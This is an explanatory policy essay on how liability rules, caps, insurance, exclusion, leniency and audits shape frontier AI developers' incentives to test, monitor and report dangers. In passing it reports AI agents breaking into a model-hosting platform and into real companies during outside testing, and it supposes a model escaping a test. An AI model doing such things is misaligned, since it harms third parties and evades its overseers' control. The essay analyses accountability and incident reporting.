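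Critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection therefore applied only to the largest harms. A careless developer whose model did $900 million of damage could owe the full amount, but it would owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that would increase liability. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

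Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the bill had no way to enforce developers' published safety plans. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when the activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Experts expected the bill to fail, and it was still in committee in the spring.

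In July Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires annual audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. SB 315 also has a safe harbour, but a much narrower one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that a developer can comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous. This avoids duplicate work but doesn't release the developer from victims' claims.

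Compulsory audits weaken the case for rewarding developers with immunity, because developers have to accept the audits anyway. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies that train frontier models to undergo independent review. The Act would also replace the state laws on frontier safety.

Other federal proposals offer protection in exchange for disclosure. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to shield AI developers from suits over their systems' mistakes if they publicly explained how the systems worked. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used the systems would remain liable for their own work, and reckless developers would get no protection, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. This could suit a diagnostic tool whose answers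 a doctor checks. It makes less sense for a chatbot that advises patients directly, because nobody with medical training checks its answers before patients rely on them.

### Caps with compulsory cover

A cap limits how much a developer can owe, however careless it was. The main American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for nuclear accidents. Electricity companies had largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The Act concentrated liability on the plants' operators, required them to buy insurance, and committed the government to cover further losses up to a limit.

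The operators now provide nearly all of this money. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large commercial reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers total about $16 billion. Above that, victims depend on Congress to provide more money.

Kierans and colleagues describe the cap on nuclear liability as the maximum insurance available to the industry, so its size depends on what insurers and operators can provide rather than on how much harm a meltdown could do. Critics have long called the cap a subsidy for nuclear power, while supporters say it gives victims a guaranteed fund. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1978.

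Price-Anderson is an imperfect precedent for AI because regulation does more than damages to keep nuclear operators careful. Operators need a federal licence, and government inspectors work at their plants. American frontier developers need no licence to train a model, so a liability cap would remove a larger part of their reason to take care.

Deciding which accidents the scheme covers would also be harder. A release of radiation is easy to recognise, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". If a criminal writes most of a computer virus himself and uses a chatbot to fix the last few errors, the victims, the chatbot's developer and the developer's insurer could reasonably disagree about whether AI caused the damage.

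#### The release example under a cap and a defence

The hypothetical release would earn $20 million and might cause a $500 million accident. Releasing it with the $7 million safeguards is best for society. Suppose the developer can pay any award, every accident leads to a claim, and courts award three times the harm, or $1.5 billion, when there is no cap. Where the law allows a reasonable-precautions defence, the $7 million safeguards count as reasonable care.

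"Accurate courts" never make a mistake about this. "Uncertain courts" blame every developer that spent $4 million or less, half of those that spent $7 million and a tenth of those that spent $12 million. The last column shows what happens to another release, which has the same risks but would earn only $11 million. That release should not go ahead, because it would cost society at least $13 million.

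| Rule | Cheapest safeguards for the developer | Its expected cost | Releases the $20m model? | Releases the $11m model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no cap | $12m | $24m | No | No |
| Strict liability, $500m cap | $7m | $13m | Yes | No |
| Strict liability, $300m cap | $4m | $10m | Yes | Yes |
| Defence, accurate courts, no cap | $7m | $7m | Yes | Yes |
| Defence, uncertain courts, no cap | $12m | $13.2m | Yes | No |
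| Defence, uncertain courts, $300m cap | $7m | $8.8m | Yes | Yes |

The $500 million cap leads the developer to the right decision every time, but only because it happens to equal the harm. Legislators would have to set the cap before they knew how much harm an accident would do. With a $300 million cap, the developer chooses weaker safeguards and releases the $11 million model. With the defence and accurate courts, the developer chooses the right safeguards but still makes the same harmful release.

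A mistake in setting the cap reduces care less when the law also allows the defence. With the defence, the developer buys the $7 million package under any cap between about $215 million and $960 million, even if court rulings are uncertain. Under strict liability, it switches to weaker safeguards once the cap falls below $375 million. If the cap is $300 million, the $11 million release goes ahead under either combination.

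Caps work badly for harms that often escape detection. If only one accident in three led to a claim, a $500 million cap would rule out the $1.5 billion award needed to make up for the accidents that led to no claim, and under strict liability the developer would buy no safeguards.

Compulsory insurance can make up for some of this lost deterrence. The developer with only $150 million bought no safeguards. Suppose the law caps liability at $300 million and requires that much insurance, and the insurer can see the developer's safeguards and charges exactly its expected loss. Insurance would cost $12 million without safeguards but only $6 million with the $4 million package, so the developer buys the package. The total cost to society falls from $20 million to $14 million. For a developer that could have paid the full $500 million, the same cap raises the total cost from $13 million to $14 million.

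### Insurers as regulators

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to reward careful clients and turn reckless ones away. Nuclear insurers seem to do this reasonably well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that they put considerable effort into pricing the risk at each reactor site. But they operate as a single pool with official approval, so they can spread a large loss over many years of premiums without fear of losing customers to a cheaper rival.

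Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two of the researchers who interviewed lawyers and insurers about cyberattacks, doubt that insurers would regulate AI developers well. They argue that cyber insurance has done little to make companies more secure. Insurers have struggled to learn which precautions prevent attacks, partly because lawyers restrict what investigators write down. An insurer that makes heavy demands can also lose business to a less demanding competitor.

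AI looks more like cybersecurity than nuclear power in these respects. Evidence from claims quickly goes out of date as new models appear, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the cost of a future one.

Insurers also have little reason to reduce losses above their policy limits. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer gains nothing when a precaution reduces a $10 billion disaster to a $5 billion one. It would reward precautions that make the disaster less likely, but not those that only make it smaller. Insurance may therefore work better for common chatbot injuries than for catastrophes.

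### Shared liability among rivals

In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer causes a disaster and can't pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power and AI revenue. Friedman based the scheme on the associations through which American insurers pay the claims of failed competitors.

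If a developer causes a $300 billion catastrophe and can pay only $100 billion, a rival with a 30% share of the remaining $200 billion would owe $60 billion. If the chance of such a catastrophe is one in a thousand each year, the rival expects to lose $60 million a year and would gain by spending up to that amount to prevent it. Friedman hopes developers would watch one another more closely, share safety methods and set up joint insurance, as many large American law firms have done.

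The developer that causes the catastrophe still loses only what it owns, so the scheme gives it no direct new reason to be careful. The scheme relies instead on pressure from the developer's rivals, which may have no right to inspect its models. Ball notes that developers could also break antitrust law by sharing safety information, although a third party could act as an intermediary.

The nuclear industry provides some evidence that shared liability can lead companies to monitor each other's safety. Reactor owners have shared the cost of large accidents since the 1970s, and after Three Mile Island in 1979 they founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. Shared liability was not their only reason, because they also feared tougher regulation and public hostility.

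Friedman's scheme could overdeter careful developers by making them pay for mistakes they could not prevent. A formula based on computing power and revenue might worsen this by charging a large, careful company more than a small, reckless one. The scheme could also run out of money. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about eight times the highest press estimate of Anthropic's market value when it listed its shares.

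### Graduated exclusion

Exclusion from public contracts needs different limits because its cost depends mainly on how much a company sells to the government. A graduated system would start with the narrowest exclusion that dealt with the problem, set an end date, and let the company return earlier if it reformed.

The World Bank already has such a system for companies that commit fraud or corruption on projects it finances. Its standard penalty is an exclusion of at least three years, which ends only when the company has met certain conditions, such as improving its compliance programme. In less serious cases the bank can issue a reprimand, or leave the company eligible as long as it makes reforms. Other large development banks generally enforce the World Bank's exclusions, but only those longer than one year.

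American debarment has some of the same features, and an agency can also let a company stay eligible if it agrees in writing to reform. Supply-chain orders have no fixed end, but Congress could make them lapse after a year unless the agency produced new evidence of danger.

Letting reformed developers return early from exclusion would make the total sanction depend less on government sales. In the hypothetical $300 million accident that harmed customers, a three-year exclusion brought one developer's total losses to $843 million, while a developer with no government sales lost $543 million. If the first developer reformed and returned after one year, its total would fall to $643 million, and the gap between the two would shrink from $300 million to $100 million.

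The shorter exclusion would also weaken deterrence. A large supplier might treat the loss of a year's contracts as an ordinary business cost, or adopt a compliance programme without following it. Agencies could reduce this danger by checking whether the reforms worked before readmitting the company.

Graduated exclusion would have made the dispute over Claude smaller but would not have resolved it. The Pentagon could have ended its own contract first, then removed Claude from weapons systems one by one, without restricting its use at the Treasury or in contractors' payroll departments. However, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could prefer to exclude Claude all at once.

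Letting sanctioned companies return early once they show that they have reformed would not have helped Anthropic either. The Pentagon objected to limits that the company had adopted deliberately, so Anthropic would have had to drop those limits to show reform.

### Which errors the designs correct

Legislators could combine several of these designs. For example, a reasonable-precautions defence would protect careful developers from excessive awards, and compulsory insurance would give developers with few assets a reason to be careful.

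| Design | Overdeterrence it corrects | Underdeterrence it corrects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable-precautions defence | Heavy sanctions on careful developers | None | Nobody pays for harm that remains after reasonable care |
| Inference of fault from a model's misconduct | None | Victims' difficulty in proving carelessness | Juries may blame careful developers |
| Certification as a complete defence | Uncertainty about what courts will accept | None | No reason to do more than the standard requires |
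| Certification as evidence | Some of that uncertainty | None | Developers still cannot predict the verdict |
| Cap alone | Awards far above the harm | None | Too little care if the cap is low or harms often go undetected |
| Cap with compulsory cover | Awards far above the harm | Developers that cannot pay | Nobody pays for harm above the cap |
| Compulsory insurance without a cap | None | Developers that cannot pay | Insurers may not observe care, and may refuse to cover the worst risks |
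| Shared residual liability | None | Harm too large for one developer to pay for | Careful developers pay for reckless rivals |
| Graduated exclusion | Losses that depend on government sales | None | Large suppliers may treat a short exclusion as a business cost |

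## Rules that protect testing and incident reporting

A cap on damages or a shorter exclusion reduces a sanction, but a developer may still save money by not looking for dangers. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) worked out what penalties would lead a company to investigate itself and report what it finds. They focused mainly on crimes by employees, but note that the basic design of these penalties also suits accidental harm under strict liability.

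### When a company gains by reporting itself

In their example, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect one offence in five. If it does monitor them, only three break the law, but the evidence it collects raises the chance of detection to one in two. With the same fine for every offence, the company expects to pay one fine without monitoring and one and a half with it. A larger fine doesn't remove this disincentive, because it raises both totals in proportion.

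Arlen and Kraakman therefore propose two penalties. A company that monitors properly and reports what it finds pays *R* for each offence, while any other company pays *N*. Monitoring saves the company money if

*M* + *n*₁*p*₁*R* ≤ *n*₀*p*₀*N*

where *M* is the cost of monitoring, *n*₁ and *p*₁ are the number of offences and the chance of detection with monitoring, and *n*₀ and *p*₀ are the same figures without it. Once the company has found an offence, it gains by reporting only if

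*R* ≤ *gN*

where *g* is the chance that the authorities would find the offence anyway. If silence carries a 25% chance of a $40 million penalty, for example, the penalty after reporting can be at most $10 million.

Suppose each offence does $10 million of harm, and spending $1 million on monitoring lowers the total cost to society from $50 million to $31 million. Arlen and Kraakman would make a company that reports an offence pay the harm divided by the chance of detection, or $20 million per offence. The higher penalty must be at least $31 million to make monitoring worthwhile. If *g* is 80%, that is also enough to induce reporting, since reporting requires a penalty of only $25 million. If *g* is 10%, however, the penalty for silence has to be $200 million. A developer with assets of $150 million would stay silent, because it would expect to lose only $15 million that way, compared with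 $20 million if it reported.

A developer that monitors AI agents faces a similar choice. Monitoring prevents break-ins mainly by letting engineers stop or retrain an agent, whereas monitored employees may behave better because they fear punishment. The developer's logs can still help others prove which model was responsible for a break-in.

Arlen and Kraakman would often reward monitoring and reporting separately. If failing at one meant losing all credit, a company that expected to fail at one might give up on both. Arlen and Kraakman would also give full credit to a company that monitored properly and found nothing, provided courts can tell what the company knew. Without that credit, companies might overspend on monitoring just to find offences before the government does.

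### Texas's defence for companies that test

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The defence also covers violations it discovers through other people's feedback or by following state guidelines. It covers violations found through an internal review if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework.

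Even without the defence, the attorney general must notify a company in writing and wait 60 days before suing. The company avoids the suit if it fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent further violations. Otherwise it owes $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable, or $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. The attorney general cannot seek these penalties over a system that nobody has deployed.

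Texas thus sets *R* at zero, but only for a narrow set of violations. The Act's main prohibitions on private developers require intent. For example, it bans systems intended to encourage suicide, so a developer whose tests show that its chatbot sometimes does this by accident has probably not broken the Act. The developer's larger worry is a negligence suit by a bereaved family. The Act does not create the right to bring such a suit, but it also does not prevent the family from using the test report as evidence.

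The defence also depends on how the company discovered the violation, and it doesn't expressly require the company to report or fix anything. Read literally, it could protect a company that found a violation through testing and left the system running, although a court might well reject that reading. It is too early to tell whether the law has led companies to test more.

### Credit from federal prosecutors

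Under a March 2026 policy, the US Justice Department will not prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses its own misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly remedies it, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. This promise does not apply in aggravating circumstances, such as severe harm or repeated offences, though prosecutors can still choose not to charge the company.

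A company that narrowly misses these terms can get a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the sentencing range, with no independent monitor. Mondaq's *2026 Mid-Year Update On DOJ Corporate And White Collar Enforcement* (2026) notes that the previous year's policy offered a fixed 75% reduction. Antitrust cases have separate rules.

The company must report directly to the Justice Department. Telling another agency or a state generally doesn't count, according to Mondaq's *U.S. DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), so OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face would not have been enough on its own. If an employee raises the problem internally and also tells the department, the company can still qualify by reporting promptly, within 120 days of the internal complaint. The policy does not protect the individuals who work for the company.

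Arlen and Kraakman's condition shows when such discounts are too small to encourage reporting. They calculated that the federal sentencing guidelines of the 1990s might reduce a large company's penalty by only 50% for reporting and cooperating. The company would then gain from reporting only if the government had at least a 50% chance of finding the offence anyway. A 75% discount lowers that threshold to 25%, and a promise not to prosecute lowers it to zero.

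But prosecution is only one of the costs. Internal investigations regularly cost millions of dollars, according to *Recalibrating The Disclosure Decision* by Steptoe, a law firm that advises companies on whether to disclose. Suppose an offence would bring a $100 million fine if prosecutors discovered it, and $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers however it became known. Reporting removes the fine but makes the $50 million loss certain. The company therefore gains by reporting only if the chance of discovery by prosecutors is above one in three.

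The chance of discovery varies widely. Steptoe considers it nearly certain in cases of fraud against the government but historically much less likely in foreign bribery. Whistleblower rewards make silence riskier, and National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* (2026) describes them as a growing incentive for employees to report. After an AI incident, a promise not to prosecute offers the developer little if no offence squarely covers what the model did, and the developer's account could still help a state attorney general who is not bound by that promise.

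There is little evidence that leniency leads to many reports. The US Justice Department declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical-device company that had reported foreign bribery, but one case doesn't show how many companies report. Coffee (2022) argues in *Crime and the Corporation* that American companies rarely report themselves and that the system offers "more carrots than sticks".

Leniency may also encourage misconduct. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that discounts for reporting or for compliance programmes can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. *Do Self-Reporting Schemes Deter Corporate Crime?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a related model in which a lower corporate penalty can lead a company to detect a manager's crime, but also reduces the punishment that the company passes on to the manager. Arlen and Kraakman's design reduces this danger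 because a company that reports still pays for the harm, and its incentive to report is the higher penalty for not reporting.

### Confidential reports in aviation and medicine

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports instead.

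NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. The FAA can still record a violation it discovers independently, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional and the pilot had no others in the previous five years, and it doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

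Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early years to more than 8,000 a month before the COVID-19 pandemic. Growth in air traffic explains part of the increase. Better equipment also made flying safer, so nobody can say how many accidents the programme prevented.

Denmark provides clearer evidence that protection increases reporting. A 2001 law made reports of aviation incidents compulsory but confidential, and largely exempted from punishment anyone who filed one. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed 980 in the first year under the law.

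Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's and run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation because there are few frontier AI developers. In July 2026, a report about an agent that broke into a public platform for AI models would have pointed to very few companies, even without names. NASA's programme protects individual pilots, so a closer equivalent might protect engineers who report a danger that their employer has ignored.

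The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the analyses of medical errors that American hospitals send to patient safety organisations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those analyses or use them in court. The protection doesn't cover medical records or documents that a hospital keeps for other purposes, such as reporting to a state. A judge can allow an analysis to be used in a criminal case if it contains important evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

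In 2019 the inspector general of the federal health department found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those hospitals, 80% said its feedback had helped them prevent harm. The inspector general's reviews of patient harm, however, show no large improvement. They found that 27% of hospital patients on Medicare suffered some harm from their care in October 2008, before most hospitals had joined a patient safety organisation, and 25% in October 2018, though changes in method make the two figures hard to compare exactly.

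### Protection for outside researchers

Independent researchers may find dangers a developer missed, but testing a model can break the developer's terms of use or even hacking laws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers follow agreed rules for disclosing flaws.

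Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Researchers must work in a way that avoids harm and use their findings mainly to improve security, so someone who demands money for keeping quiet gets no protection. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or private companies. It also may not cover a researcher who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, because such behavior by a chatbot is not a security flaw in the usual sense.

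The Pentagon's experience suggests that legal permission encourages people to report flaws. Until 2016, researchers had no clear legal way to report flaws in its public websites. That year, the Pentagon invited outsiders to look for them under published rules, and by March 2024 it had handled 50,000 reports.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting AI researchers and auditors only if they follow established good practice, and without leaving a gap in liability. Avoiding that gap matters because models broke into real companies while the outside tester Irregular was testing them. A researcher may need protection from the developer, but if the researcher's test damages someone else's system, the owner should still be able to sue.

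### Evidence for victims

Protecting reports can keep evidence from the people a model has harmed. How serious this is depends on whether a rule protects only the report or also excuses the harm.

| Rule | What it protects | What victims can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Texas's testing defence | A company from state penalties | Sue under ordinary law and ask for the test report |
| Justice Department leniency | A company from prosecution or part of a fine | Sue, perhaps with the help of the company's admissions |
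| NASA's reporting system | A pilot from an FAA fine or suspension | Sue, using flight data and witnesses |
| Hospital safety privilege | The hospital's analysis from use in court | Sue, using medical records and witnesses |
| Researcher protection | A good-faith researcher from prosecution or a developer's lawsuit | Sue a researcher whose test harms them |

A patient can still sue despite the hospital privilege because the medical record shows what happened. A chatbot's conversation logs could serve the same purpose, so a law could protect the developer's analysis while requiring the developer to keep the logs and give them to victims. But without the test report, a family would find it hard to win punitive damages, and the developer would have less reason to fix a flaw when the fix is expensive.

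A temporary privilege could reduce this problem. For example, a developer might have 60 days to report a dangerous test result to a regulator and begin repairs. If it did neither, victims could use the result in court. Arlen and Kraakman write that at least 18 American states had created a similar privilege for environmental audits by the end of 1996, generally on condition that the company promptly reported and corrected any violation.

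They still thought the audit privilege was a poor design. It kept evidence about guilty employees from prosecutors, who then had to spend money rediscovering what the company already knew. It also made companies less afraid to look for violations but gave them no added reason to do so. Secrecy likewise gave the developer no added reason to run the $1 million model test, which it skipped even when courts could not see the result.

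Victims can lose out even when a privilege appears not to cover the evidence they need, because hospitals and patients disagree about its scope. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled that hospitals could not use the federal Act to withhold incident records that the state constitution entitles patients to see. An AI law would need to define the protected analysis narrowly, or developers could try to label ordinary engineering records as safety reviews.

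### Compulsory reports and outside evaluators

The EU AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

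A voluntary 2025 code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, adds reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff linked its models to the Hugging Face attack, so under the code it probably had until about 25 July to report the breach. But the Commission could not have fined OpenAI for missing that date, because its power to fine these providers began only on 2 August.

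Near misses are the largest gap. If a model escaped from a test and engineers stopped it before it harmed anyone, the Act's definition would probably not apply, even though the escape could be as informative as a successful attack. It is also unclear how far the duty covers a model that its developer uses only internally, such as OpenAI's research prototype. The Act promises no fixed discount for reporting, so a developer that fears a fine of up to 3% of its turnover may still not report an incident, hoping that it goes unnoticed. Trout and colleagues would make disclosure compulsory for severe incidents and leave the rest to the anonymous database, which could capture some near misses.

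#### Independent audits

Audits make it riskier for a developer to stay silent, because someone outside the company examines its records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a developer's internal use of models, its security and how it makes decisions, as well as the products it releases. Most outside assessments now rely on public information. Developers that do open their records can heavily influence what outsiders examine and when those outsiders publish their findings.

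*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The paper recommends that the leading developers soon adopt the second, which relies less on what the company chooses to tell the auditor. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company at the fourth level, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth levels. Ball, Weil and Ramakrishnan, who disagree about liability, all contributed to the proposal, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every part of it.

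#### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside the developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot block the evaluators' reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays before publication.

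This is much deeper access than the six days that METR and Redwood Research eventually had to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Such access also gives companies more reason to report under Arlen and Kraakman's condition. If evaluators who can publish their findings raise the chance of discovery from 10% to 80%, the penalty needed to get a company to report falls from $200 million to $25 million. An outside evaluator may also notice a danger that the company would have preferred not to investigate.

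#### Why liability needs regulation beside it

Besides extra damages for failing to investigate, Ramakrishnan considers other ways to discourage ignorance without creating a regulator. A legislature could penalise a developer that hired no independent evaluators, or make its directors personally liable if a catastrophe followed. It could also penalise a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable company used. But these measures apply only after a model has hurt someone, and a developer could still hope that no victim would be able to prove it.

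Liability can also make a company in financial trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion faces a probable $8 billion judgment in two years. Rushing out a risky model that might earn $4 billion could save the company. If the model instead causes another disaster, the shareholders lose little more, because the first judgment would have bankrupted the company anyway. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection and fears that a struggling frontier developer might race even faster towards superhuman AI.

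He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks before harm occurs, and must give government officials or independent experts the power to check. If the law required the $1 million test, a developer could not choose to stay ignorant, however a jury might later use the result. Regulators could still demand tests that cost more than they are worth, especially for dangers that nobody understands well. But a regulator can drop a test once its results show it is useless, and without testing there are no results to learn from. An inspector with a legal right of entry could also stay after an unwelcome finding, whereas METR can work at Anthropic only with the company's consent.
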